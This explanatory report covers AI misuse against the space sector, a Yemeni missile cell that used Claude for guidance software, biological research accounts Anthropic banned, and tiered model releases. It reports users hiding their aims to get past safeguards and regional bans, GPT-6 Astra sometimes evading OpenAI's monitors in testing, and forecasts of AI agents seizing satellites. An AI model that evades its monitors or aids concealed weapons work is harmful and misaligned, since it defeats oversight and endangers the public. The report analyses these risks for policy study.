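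Ground equipment is easier to repair than a satellite, but also easier to reach. IMDA's *Trends in Cyber Threats to Satellite Communications Systems* (2026), a Singaporean government advisory, warns that attackers often target satellite operations indirectly, by interfering with signals, stealing passwords or exploiting weaknesses in internet-connected office systems. Several operators may also share a ground station or rent time on the same network of stations, so one failure can affect them all. Kratos' *Adversary Use of AI* makes a similar point about cloud-based ground systems, though Kratos sells products for this market and benefits if operators worry.

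For *Space Sector Faced More Than One Cyberattack Per Day in 2025*, Poirier (2026) searched criminal forums, hundreds of Telegram channels and other open sources, and found 407 cyber operations against the sector. The sector includes manufacturers, agencies and their suppliers, and criminals often want only data or money, so the figure is not a count of attacks on satellites. Mayer Brown's *Securing the Final Frontier* (2025) reports that ransomware gangs, which lock or steal a company's data and demand payment, targeted about 25 space organisations in 2024.

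### The Viasat attack

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and other European countries. The modems connected customers to KA-SAT, a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. Several governments blamed Russia.

The hackers got into the ground network that managed Viasat's modems and wiped the modems' memory. They didn't need to touch the satellite, which kept working. In Germany, a manufacturer lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, though they went on generating power. Viasat had to ship tens of thousands of replacement modems.

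OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT, so the attack shows what a capable state could do without a modern chatbot. Because that baseline is already high, AI helps such a state only if it makes an attack like this faster, cheaper or more damaging. A small group that could not have done anything similar in 2022 has much more to gain from AI.

### Russian and Chinese hackers' research

In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced they had shut down accounts belonging to five state-linked hacking groups. One was Forest Blizzard, also known as Fancy Bear, which Microsoft links to Unit 26165 of Russian military intelligence. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), the group mainly used the company's models to research radar imaging and satellite communication protocols, the rules by which satellites and ground equipment exchange data. It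 also asked for help with simple programming.

The companies could see the hackers' questions but not why they asked them. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) suggests the research may have related to conventional military operations in Ukraine. An army might study satellite communications to attack them, to listen in or to protect its own. It might study radar imaging to learn what enemy satellites can see.

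OpenAI wrote that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious cyber tasks, compared with public tools that don't use AI. OpenAI based that judgement on earlier red teaming of GPT-4, not on a measurement of what Forest Blizzard had gained. The judgement is still plausible here because Russia has operated satellites since 1957 and has plenty of engineers who understand them. Microsoft also found no significant attacks that used the models it was monitoring, and it is unknown whether the group ever used what it learned. The case is good evidence that a military hacking group was interested in satellites, but it only weakly supports the claim that AI helped the group attack one.

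OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a similar case from that year, in which hackers linked to China looked for public information on American military technology, including satellite communications and the locations of particular ground terminals. OpenAI banned the accounts and found no evidence that its models had given the hackers abilities they could not have got from public sources.

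In both cases OpenAI asked whether the information was available elsewhere, but this leaves out the time saved. Andrzej Olchawa, a space security engineer, told Pultarova that understanding a spacecraft's data once meant studying thousands of technical pages, and that language models have made this far easier for people from outside the industry. If he is right, the models do provide uplift in research, probably more to novices than to Russian military intelligence. But this is an expert's impression, and no published trial has tested it.

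### The missile cell in Yemen

The second major case is more serious because the users were building weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a cell in northern Yemen with three programmes: a guided rocket, a multi-stage ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle, which manoeuvres through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. The ballistic missile would pass through space on its way to the target.

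The cell used Claude instead of human software engineers to develop the software that steers and stabilises a vehicle in flight. Its members ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all, partly because the cell hid what it was doing.

The cell test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, since the members returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they produced a working weapon, and it banned the accounts and shared information with governments and other companies. By then, however, the cell had built simulation tools that it could use offline.

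This is stronger evidence of uplift than the Russian case, because the cell gave Claude work that would otherwise have needed skilled people and found the results good enough to keep coming back. But there is no comparison group, so it is unclear how much Claude helped. It might have made the project possible if the cell had no engineers able to write the software, or saved time if the cell had a few. Anthropic says the people in its weapons development cases already had expertise in the hardware and access to it, so the cell was not made up of novices.

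The baseline also depends on who the members were. The Houthi movement, which controls much of northern Yemen, already has long-range missiles and has received help from Iran. If the cell worked for the Houthis, it could have drawn on those resources as well as Claude. An independent group would have started with far less, so Claude's contribution would look larger.

The failed test shows less than it might seem to, because rockets often fail in development for reasons that may have nothing to do with software, and engineers learn from failures. The result of the next test would be more useful, but Anthropic lost sight of the project when it banned the accounts. The bans were still worthwhile because they took away help with debugging just when the cell wanted it, although they couldn't take back finished code.

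Anthropic describes five other weapons-related cases, three in China and two in Russia. In one, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude while trying to buy goods with both civilian and military uses, including several thousand space-grade solar wafers, which can power satellites. The customers were probably in the Russian government and defence industry, and the manager's briefings described the purchases as a way to evade European trade controls. Anthropic banned the account. It notes that such activity is hard to detect because each request, for a price or a list of suppliers, looks like ordinary office work.

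### Tests of weapons software and new classifiers

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports tests of how well AI models can write software for conventional weapons. In three tasks, the models wrote flight software for a simulated small drone, which had to fly into a vehicle, drop a weight on a target, or reach a destination when satellite navigation might be unreliable. The models saw how each launch went and could then revise their code.

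Claude Opus 5 did best overall, but only 20 per cent of its 540 launches across all nine levels of difficulty succeeded. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China, succeeded on 1.6 per cent of launches and Claude Sonnet 5 on 0.7 per cent. When the target was a brightly coloured parked car, Claude Opus 5 hit it on 80 per cent of launches. The weaker models did much better at dropping a weight on a stationary target, where Kimi K3 succeeded on 83 per cent of flights.

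These percentages are less precise than they look. Each level of the first task had five trials of 12 launches, but launches within a trial depend on the same evolving code, so the score for a level is based on something closer to five independent attempts than 60. The large gap between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is convincing, but the small one between Claude Mythos Preview (13 per cent) and Claude Mythos 5 (10 per cent) could easily be due to chance.

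The navigation task is the one most closely related to satellites. Jamming drowns out the signals from GPS satellites, while spoofing replaces them with false ones. Armies use both to stop drones and missiles from finding their targets. With a clean signal, every model except Sonnet 5 could fly the route. When GPS dropped out, Opus 5 got within five metres of the destination on about a third of its flights, and the other models did worse. None coped well with subtle spoofing. Jamming therefore still protected the simulated targets fairly well against software written by these models working alone.

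Anthropic calls the results a floor because the models had no internet access and no human partner. This is fair for software, but the company also says that it did not measure uplift directly, that simulation can't replace hardware tests, and that materials and manufacturing remain important constraints. Testing a long-range missile also costs much more than testing a small drone, because each test destroys an expensive missile, while the drone can be flown again. The results therefore provide little evidence of how much AI could help with the cell's larger projects.

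After finding the misuse, Anthropic introduced classifiers to detect and block requests related to weapons development and high-yield explosives. It expects them to be imperfect because the same engineering has civilian and military uses. For its nuclear classifier, Anthropic published the shares of harmful prompts it caught and harmless prompts it flagged. Publishing the same figures for the new classifiers would show how often they block ordinary drone engineering.

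### The search for a confirmed attack

Poirier, a researcher at the Swiss university ETH Zurich, told Pultarova that there had been no known AI-enabled cyberattack on space systems. The war that began in February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, was a good opportunity for one. In Via Satellite's *The Space Sector Under Cyber Fire in the US-Israel-Iran War* (2026), Poirier identified at least 25 cyber operations against the space sector between 28 February and 30 April. The operations did not seem to have affected satellites in orbit, and the attackers always got in through ground systems or company networks.

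Some of the operations were serious, if the attackers' claims are true. Cyberban News, a Telegram channel linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, claimed that the hacking group Mobir had deleted more than 500 terabytes of data from satellite companies in the United Arab Emirates. The channel later released a video that seems to show some of the deletion. Mobir also claimed to have disrupted the network of the Saudi operator Arabsat, but gave no details. Poirier considers it unclear whether that attack happened.

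In Via Satellite's *Space Sector Faces 400% Surge in Cyberattacks Amid Iran War, Experts Say* (2026), Norm Laudermilch, the head of information security at the satellite imaging company Vantor, said that AI had made it easier for attackers to get started and had increased the scale and complexity of attacks. He reported activity about 400 per cent above the pre-war level. Poirier's public count fell from more than 67 operations during the Iran-Israel war of June 2025 to 25 in the first two months of the 2026 war, though she thinks the later operations were more sophisticated and the count is too low. The two figures measure different things, because a company's security team sees suspicious events on its network that never become public and so never enter a researcher's count.

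Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an AI-enabled attack on a space system. If a hacker uses a chatbot to write a deceptive email to a satellite company's accountant, AI has helped in an attack on the space sector, but no satellite is in danger. This has very probably happened, since satellite companies use the same email and cloud services as organisations that hackers have already targeted with AI. Anthropic found that a Russian espionage group used AI at every stage of its operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and that AI carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations in Anthropic's report.

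It is also hard to confirm that AI was used in an attack. A victim can examine the malicious software left on its computers but usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it. The AI company can see the conversations but may not know what happened to the target. If the attacker ran an open-weight model on their own computer, nobody else has a record. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore decent evidence that AI has not caused a spectacular attack on satellites, but not good evidence that it has played no part in smaller ones.

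### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" rating

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the higher of the two capability thresholds in its safety framework. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than "High". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

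According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can do the first of these with the right tools and access. The rating describes the model's capabilities rather than what an ordinary user can get from it. OpenAI trained Astra to resist attempts to get past its refusals, and can make it more cautious with users the company considers high-risk. The company also monitors Astra's tool use for misbehaviour. However, when testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

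The rating is not specific to satellites, but it matters to satellite operators. Their ground stations, cloud services and office networks use much of the same software as other industries, so a model that can break into many well-defended systems could probably break into some of these. It is less clear whether a model could break into the satellites themselves, because their software is often specialised and outsiders may not have a copy to test. Current models can quickly make sense of unfamiliar code and manuals, so this obscurity offers less protection than it once did.

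Operators also have less time to respond. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that advanced AI was changing attackers' abilities within months, not years. If an AI tool finds 60 serious flaws in an operator's software, and the operator's staff can test and install ten fixes a month, fixing them all takes six months, even if the tool finds nothing new. During that time, an attacker with a similar tool needs only one unfixed flaw within reach.

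Laudermilch concluded that companies have to stop treating prevention as their top priority and concentrate on detecting and containing attacks. Poirier was more moderate, arguing that operators can't fix everything on a satellite and should start with the flaws that are most critical and most likely to be exploited. Poirier's advice seems better, because prevention is still practical on the ground, where attackers nearly always get in and fixes are much easier to install than in orbit.

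### AI for the defenders

The same abilities help defenders, who can look for flaws before anyone exploits them. Toropin (2026), in *AI-assisted tool helped secure satellite communication system after 2022 Russian hacking*, reports that technology from the security company Atalanta was instrumental in securing Viasat's network after the 2022 attack. In 2026, Atalanta released Argo, a product based on that technology. Argo combines mathematical analysis with AI to examine software and connected systems for weaknesses, and Atalanta calls it the first commercial system able to do this so comprehensively. The work at Viasat is stronger evidence than a demonstration because it took place on a real network that had already been attacked, but it doesn't show how many flaws the technology missed.

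Defenders have the source code and manuals for their own systems and can test them openly. But they also have to fix the flaws they find, and according to Via Satellite, most space companies lack the time or staff to test fixes, install them, check that they are compatible and avoid interrupting service. AI may help with some of that work too, since current models can write and test software, but someone still has to decide whether to risk updating a satellite that nobody can reach in person.

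Better detection in orbit would help both defenders and researchers. Poirier notes that there are almost no reports of attacks that began on the spacecraft itself, which could mean either that they don't happen or that nobody has the data to notice them. The US Department of Homeland Security has released research to support threat detection on board satellites. Government spending is also rising. *NRO Official Details New Cyber Office With $250M Budget* (Waterman, 2026) reports on a new cyber protection office at the National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and operates American spy satellites.

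### Warnings of mass satellite loss

Researchers at CR14, a cybersecurity centre in Estonia, gave Pultarova a much more alarming forecast. Kristjan Keskküla, who runs its space training range, fears that AI agents could take over satellites and make them collide with others, perhaps in as little as two years. One crash could produce thousands of fragments, which might hit more satellites and make low orbits unsafe for years. About 15,800 satellites were active in May 2026, according to *AI takeover using space assets*.

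CR14's experts practise attacking and defending virtual copies of satellites, so they know the subject well. But for their forecast to come true, an AI would have to take control of a satellite that can manoeuvre, keep the operator from taking it back, and steer it into another object. Satellites in low orbit can pass each other at ten kilometres per second or more, so a timing error of a hundredth of a second can mean missing by 100 metres. If the target is a satellite, its operator may also see the danger and move it.

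Even an attack that caused a collision would not necessarily start a cascade. In 2009 a working American satellite and a dead Russian one accidentally collided, producing roughly 2,000 fragments large enough to track. Operators have had to steer around the debris since, but low orbit has remained usable. Low orbit is far more crowded now, so the next large collision could be worse. A cascade would still probably take years or decades to develop.

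Sceptics doubt that attackers would bother to hack satellites. Poirier describes doing so as complex and tedious, and considers physical strikes the most effective way to disrupt space services. In March 2026 a Hezbollah missile destroyed ground stations in Israel belonging to the satellite company SES. Laudermilch compared attacking the spacecraft itself to hacking a car's computer when a knife in the tyre would do. Clayton Swope, who helps write a yearly assessment of space threats at the think tank CSIS, said in May that the past year was not very different from earlier years, though jamming, spoofing, cyberattacks and close approaches had become somewhat more common and more sophisticated.

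The sceptics are more persuasive about the next two years. But their argument rests on what attackers have done so far, which reflects how hard each method used to be. If AI made hacking a satellite as easy as a crude physical attack, attackers would have less reason to prefer the physical attack. A state with its own satellites would still hesitate to fill their orbits with debris, but a small group with none would have less to lose, and AI would also help such groups most.

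A widespread loss of satellite service is a more realistic danger than the loss of many satellites. The Viasat attack, which happened before ChatGPT was released, cut off customers in several countries without damaging the satellite. An attacker who repeated it with better tools could do great harm to hospitals, ships or emergency services.

### No threshold for space

None of the three largest American developers has a capability threshold for attacks on space systems. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, among other risks. Anthropic's scaling policy covers chemical and biological weapons and AI research. In its September report on misuse, Anthropic sorted cases into seven areas, from biological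 misuse to fraud, and put the Yemeni missile case under conventional weapons.

Two kinds of rule therefore cover different parts of the risk. Cyber thresholds apply to a model that can break into satellite control systems, and the developer has to test for this ability before release. A company's terms of use prohibit help with rockets, jamming equipment or anti-satellite weapons under a general ban on weapons work. This ban sets no ability threshold, so the developer doesn't have to find out in advance how much its model could help. Anthropic learned about the cell in Yemen from its users' conversations, and did not run its weapons tests until the same year.

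Cyber tests don't cover the physical side of space attacks, and even a good hacking test may not include the old or specialised equipment that satellites use. But developers could reasonably object that a threshold for every industry would be unworkable, since power grids and water systems also matter and the same hacking skills threaten all of them. Adding space-related tasks to the existing cyber and weapons tests would probably be enough, without a separate threshold.

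Anthropic names space warfare as an area where better algorithms would be valuable and where it wants to develop tests that give early warning. Someone could run such a test on virtual satellites like CR14's. If only half of the attacking teams had an AI model, the test would measure uplift, which no published study has done for space systems. The teams would not attack real satellites, but the results would still need careful handling.

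Proposals for governments are older and mostly don't mention AI. In 2018 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published guidelines for anti-satellite tests. Under these guidelines, states should create no debris if possible, test at low altitude if they must create some, so that it soon falls out of orbit, and warn others beforehand. In 2023 UNIDIR surveyed the risks of military AI as groundwork for confidence-building measures, steps such as sharing information that make misunderstandings less likely. Advance warnings and information sharing could both help in space. If a satellite suddenly changes course towards another country's, its owner might be attacking, or might have lost control of it to a hacker or a faulty AI system. A direct line between operators would let the owner explain a loss of control before anyone retaliates.

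Such measures work only between governments that want to avoid a conflict, and the same is largely true of the Outer Space Treaty and the export rules for missile technology. They do little to stop a cell that is trying to build missiles in secret. The practical options against such a cell are still to restrict the hardware, watch for misuse and make the ground networks harder to break into.

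## Biological research accounts that Anthropic blocked in 2026

The Anthropic report that described the missile cell in Yemen also covers five cases of biological research that could have helped someone develop a weapon. Anthropic believes it is the first company to publish evidence of this kind from its own service. The users were working scientists who had all got around Anthropic's ban on use from certain regions. Their projects had plausible medical aims, and Anthropic does not say that any of the scientists intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries because identifying them could put them at risk.

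Because these cases come from real use, they show what trained researchers ask a model to do when nobody has set them a task, which uplift trials can't show. They are much weaker evidence of how the researchers intended to use the results.

### The five projects

In May 2026 Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, to study changes that would help the virus spread and evade the immune system. Such work can contribute to vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. Because chikungunya circulates naturally, a deliberate release would be hard to tell from an ordinary outbreak. The researchers seemed to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military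 research institute.

The classifier stopped every exchange about the application. Anthropic then banned the accounts involved, but the service through which the researchers reached Claude was running again within days. Claude later helped edit documents about the research, which described the changes to the virus as losses of function instead of gains. Anthropic infers from these documents that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. It does not say which models were involved.

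The second case concerned avian influenza, which has killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections but does not yet spread efficiently between humans. Over several weeks, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how the virus adapts to mammals and why it causes severe disease beyond the lungs. Answering these questions could help health authorities recognise a dangerous natural variant early, but the planned experiments could also create a dangerous variant, which might escape in an accident. The plan was at an early stage, but the research group probably had samples of the virus.

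All of the second researcher's conversations were with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic attributes this choice of models to its classifiers, which block such work on its stronger models. It estimates that the weaker models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

In the third case, Claude Opus 5, a much more capable model, drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. The proposed research concerned the genes that orthopoxviruses, which include smallpox and mpox, use to disable the body's defences. The applicants, at a state-linked infectious disease laboratory, planned to work with live viruses to learn how to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen its ability to evade immunity. The classifier did not block the work, given its stated focus on weakening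 the virus.

The last two cases involved toxins, which can't spread from person to person. One researcher used Claude to catalogue substances from animal venoms and look for improved versions, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and antidepressants. Some of the substances act on targets involved in paralysis and derive from toxins under international export controls. The other researcher was redesigning a range of toxins by computer for a national research programme, also with largely medical aims. The work included part of a bacterial toxin and a protein from a virus on the World Health Organization's list of priority diseases. This researcher wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and told it to keep the descriptions of the toxin and the viral protein vague.

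The classifier let most of the toxin work through. Anthropic had designed it to keep novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these users were specialists studying new compounds. The company banned both accounts in May 2026 for breaking its regional rules. Anthropic does not name the models they used, but none of the five cases involved Claude Fable or Mythos, its most capable families.

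"Blocked" is only partly accurate for the five cases. The classifier blocked the chikungunya application and, according to Anthropic, kept the influenza researcher from using the stronger models. In the other three cases, the researchers got much of what they asked for before they lost their accounts.

The value of the help is unclear because none of the cases has a comparison group. Help with the orthopoxvirus application probably saved its writer days or weeks. That could speed up a research programme, but a laboratory that employs virologists can write its own applications. All the help was with research and development, the first stage of the threat chain, and much of it was with paperwork.

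### Why intent is hard to judge

The Biological Weapons Convention, like the Chemical Weapons Convention, permits or forbids work largely according to its purpose. A laboratory may study a dangerous virus to make a vaccine but not to make a weapon, and the early experiments for both can be the same. The link to a military institute does not establish the work's purpose either, since armies also develop vaccines and treatments for their soldiers.

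Some of the suspicious-looking secrecy in these cases has an innocent explanation. Anyone in a region that Anthropic doesn't serve has to hide their location to use Claude, whether they are working on a weapon or an ordinary medicine. The vague progress reports are more troubling, though scientists also keep details from commercial rivals and from officials who don't need them.

Suppose that 100 research groups in such a region use Claude, and two of them work for a weapons programme. If all 100 hide their location, that doesn't help to identify the two. But if both weapons groups and ten of the other 98 ask for vague reports, a group that asks for them has a two in twelve chance of working on weapons, or about 17 per cent. That is more than eight times the original 2 per cent and would justify a closer look, but an accusation on this basis would be wrong five times out of six.

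Scientists in a weapons programme may not know what their work is for. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. Ken Alibek, a senior official who defected to the United States in 1992, described scientists who learned the real purpose of their work only after a promotion. If such a scientist had used a chatbot, they could have described their aims honestly, and the conversations might have contained no sign of a weapon.

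Outside experts who read the report before publication were less cautious than the company. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence, called the users "state-sponsored biological weapons developers", Dustin Volz of The New York Times reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the findings supported concerns that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens.

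Both statements go further than the published evidence. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon. Weber may have been drawing on what he learned about state programmes while in government, but readers can't check that against cases described without names or countries.

The cases do show that researchers with links to states are willing to break rules to use American AI models. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions in states it considers adversaries and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for harm. The search is a better guide to what is typical than the five cases, which Anthropic chose because they were unusual. Neither the search nor the cases show that anyone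 sought or made a weapon, and Anthropic says it does not consider the cases a sign of an imminent threat.

### The limits of a classifier

Anthropic concludes that no classifier can both allow the beneficial uses and prevent the harmful ones in highly technical areas like these, because a classifier's output depends on what a user writes. If a vaccine researcher and a weapons developer write the same thing, the classifier must either allow both requests or block both.

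Suppose 1,000 laboratories ask for help with a study of how a virus evades immunity, and one of them is working on a weapon. If the requests are indistinguishable, blocking them all stops the weapons developer and 999 harmless laboratories. A classifier that blocks half of them at random stops about 500 harmless laboratories and has only an even chance of stopping the dangerous one. Making the classifier stricter or looser doesn't separate the two groups, because at every setting it is equally likely to block a harmless request or a dangerous one. A better classifier would help only if the requests differed in some way that it could detect.

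Nuclear misuse is easier for a classifier to detect because government specialists could list signs of weapons work. In advanced virology, a suspicious project and a harmless one may differ only in what happens after the research is finished.

A company therefore needs more information to do better. Anthropic wants to know who users are and where they work, and to keep records of conversations so it can see patterns that no single request reveals. It argues that the most advanced biological abilities can be offered safely only through trusted access, which gives vetted users abilities that the public can't have. Weber also wants to limit such tools to trusted researchers.

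Vetting would help most against people who lie about who they are and institutions that a company has decided not to serve, and less against insiders. A Biopreparat scientist would have had excellent qualifications, and the FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters worked at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. The influenza researcher also worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional setting. Keeping records might catch some people whom vetting misses, because a long project is harder to disguise than a single request, but the company would then hold confidential research belonging to thousands of honest scientists.

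Classifiers still serve their purpose of keeping novices from getting help with known weapons, and the influenza case suggests that they can also limit what an expert gets. But in the chikungunya case, when Claude refused a request, the user could take it to another company's model with looser safeguards, so one developer's caution may do little unless others match it.

### A company as judge

In ABC7 Chicago's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun said that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI are in the uncomfortable position of being expected to decide what is safe and to make "value judgments at societal scale without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight".

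In the biological cases, Anthropic wrote the rules, investigated the users, decided which to ban and published the only account of what the users had done. Because it withheld their names, outsiders cannot ask the scientists for their side. The company also had a commercial interest in looking vigilant, because it planned to sell shares to the public that autumn.

Anthropic did not answer Thickstun directly, but its report gives a partial answer. The company says it acted "out of an abundance of caution" because the evidence no longer rules out that its models could help with dangerous research. It shared findings with governments and other developers where it thought this appropriate, showed the report to outside experts before publication, and says it wants to start a discussion with governments and the industry. A company that runs a model also can't avoid deciding whether to answer dangerous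 requests, since answering them is itself a decision.

This is a good argument for acting before governments have settled the rules, but not for leaving the decision with companies permanently. Weber and Monarez could comment on the report, but they had no power to overrule a ban or order an investigation. A public body with access to the evidence could review such decisions without publishing the scientists' names, much as courts already handle confidential material.

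Anthropic banned the accounts in the two toxin cases for using Claude from a region where it offers no service, so it did not have to decide what the toxins were for. This rule is easier to apply than a judgement about intent, but it is only loosely related to the danger. A scientist doing the same work in a permitted country would not have broken it, and an honest researcher in an excluded country loses access however useful their medicine might be.

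Bans also make the threat harder to understand. Anthropic notes that researchers unintentionally disclosed valuable secrets to Claude, and that AI companies can now see things that governments can't. Once a company bans an account, it can no longer see what the user is doing unless they return. In the chikungunya case, activity after the first bans revealed how far the research had progressed. This potential loss of information is a reason to involve the authorities early, but it doesn't justify helping a suspected weapons project in order to watch it.

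### What security officials say about real attackers

Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, gave his annual speech on 13 October 2026, a month after Anthropic's report. He said the greatest concern about AI misuse was that terrorists would develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) reported that he also said this potential had not yet been realised.

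McCallum said MI5 had caught would-be attackers using AI to try to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. He presented biological weapons as a future danger, so these people should not be counted as biological plotters. He also said "try to improve", which leaves open whether the AI helped.

He worried mainly about uplift to people with few skills. According to CNN, he warned that AI could make relatively unsophisticated attackers more capable if governments did not limit the technology effectively. Ackerman and colleagues also put more weight on low-skill attackers.

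EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) discussed McCallum's speech alongside Anthropic's five cases, but McCallum was talking about terrorists, while Anthropic's users were trained scientists, mostly with state support. The cases therefore don't confirm his warning, and his statement that it has not yet come true doesn't establish what the scientists were doing. The cases fit better with Hersman and Nelson's complaint that the focus on lone terrorists leaves states under-examined.

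In its 2024 report on compliance with arms control treaties, the US State Department assessed that Russia and North Korea had offensive biological weapons programmes. Of China, it said only that some research with both civilian and military uses raised concerns about compliance. Weber went further, telling Volz that all three countries continue to develop prohibited biological weapons. Assessments like these help explain why Anthropic treats a link to a state institution as a warning sign. But a government can have a weapons programme while most of its virologists work on ordinary diseases, so an assessment of a country is weak evidence about a particular scientist.

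McCallum also announced a new AI Threat Assessment Centre. According to EconoTimes, it is based at MI5 and draws on the UK AI Security Institute and other agencies. It could help with the problem Anthropic faced. A company sees what a user asks but usually not who employs them or what else they are doing, which an intelligence agency may know without ever seeing the conversations.

Other researchers also treat a large attack as a future event. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to the first major terrorist attack that uses AI with cyber, biological or chemical means. It makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the attack might occur, which is useful because warnings in this field can otherwise stay plausible indefinitely.

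### Chatbots in criminal investigations

Police investigating violent crimes have begun to find chatbot conversations. In February 2026, police in Seoul said that a woman suspected of killing two men with drugged drinks had asked ChatGPT about the dangers of combining drugs with alcohol. They treated her questions as evidence that she knew the mixture could kill, and sought a murder charge instead of a lesser one. The case involved individual victims and medicines, so it differs greatly from a chemical attack on a crowd.

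Two American investigations in 2025 involved conventional explosives. After a soldier blew up a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel on New Year's Day, the local sheriff said the man had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack, the first such case the sheriff knew of in the United States. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given the man information already available on the internet and warned him against harmful or illegal activities. In June, federal investigators said the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May had used an AI chat program to research explosives.

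These statements show that the men used chatbots, but not that the chatbots made a difference. The Las Vegas bomber was in the US Army's special forces and had years of military training, so he already had considerable skill. To show uplift, we would need to know what each man could have done with a search engine instead, and criminal investigators have little reason to find that out.

Anthropic argues that attackers who show open malice are often unsophisticated, because a careful attacker would hide it. But even an unsophisticated attacker may ask a question that sounds harmless. In the Seoul case, the chatbot had only the suspect's questions, while the police could infer intent from them because two people had already died.

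## The release of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under tiered access

In June 2026, a month after its classifier blocked the chikungunya application, Anthropic released its most capable model yet under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and passed most questions about biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted and was for organisations Anthropic had vetted. Anthropic had concluded that the model could help people with basic training make known weapons but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to make new ones. The second part of that conclusion was a close judgement, and critics still dispute how Anthropic reached it. A US government order interrupted access within days, but Anthropic kept the two-version arrangement and has used it for every Fable and Mythos release since.

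### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic's capability thresholds come from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety commitments that Anthropic (2023) first published in September 2023 and has revised many times. The policy has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 defines both.

A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known weapon and use it to cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. A well-funded team with such a model could design, check and deploy a new weapon without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

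The two levels call for different safeguards because they concern different attackers. Someone with basic training who wants a known weapon will probably ask about a fairly short list of subjects, so a classifier can block those and allow the rest of biology. A well-funded team working on something new would ask the sort of questions vaccine researchers ask, as Anthropic's five biological cases illustrate. A classifier meant to stop such a team has to cover a large part of research biology, so it will also block many honest scientists.

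### A close decision

Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, although it had not proved this. Experts found that the model gave specific, usable information that saved even specialists a lot of time, and the company treats a model this capable as CB-1 unless there is compelling evidence against it. Automated test scores were mixed. On one long virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, slightly below its predecessor's 0.81 and the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps that earned marks, rather than to a real loss of ability.

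Whether the model had reached CB-2 was harder to decide. The strongest evidence that it had came from an earlier round of the crop disease exercise that Anthropic later ran with Mythos 5.1. This round had six teams, three with a plant disease specialist and three with a general microbiologist. Two of the teams with a general microbiologist beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the teams' 16 hours of work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

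Anthropic took this as a sign that the model could let generalists stand in for world-leading specialists on at least some tasks. That may be true, but six teams are too few to show it. If a team's specialty made no difference, general teams would still have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. No team worked without the model, either in this round or in the later one, in which the specialist teams scored slightly higher.

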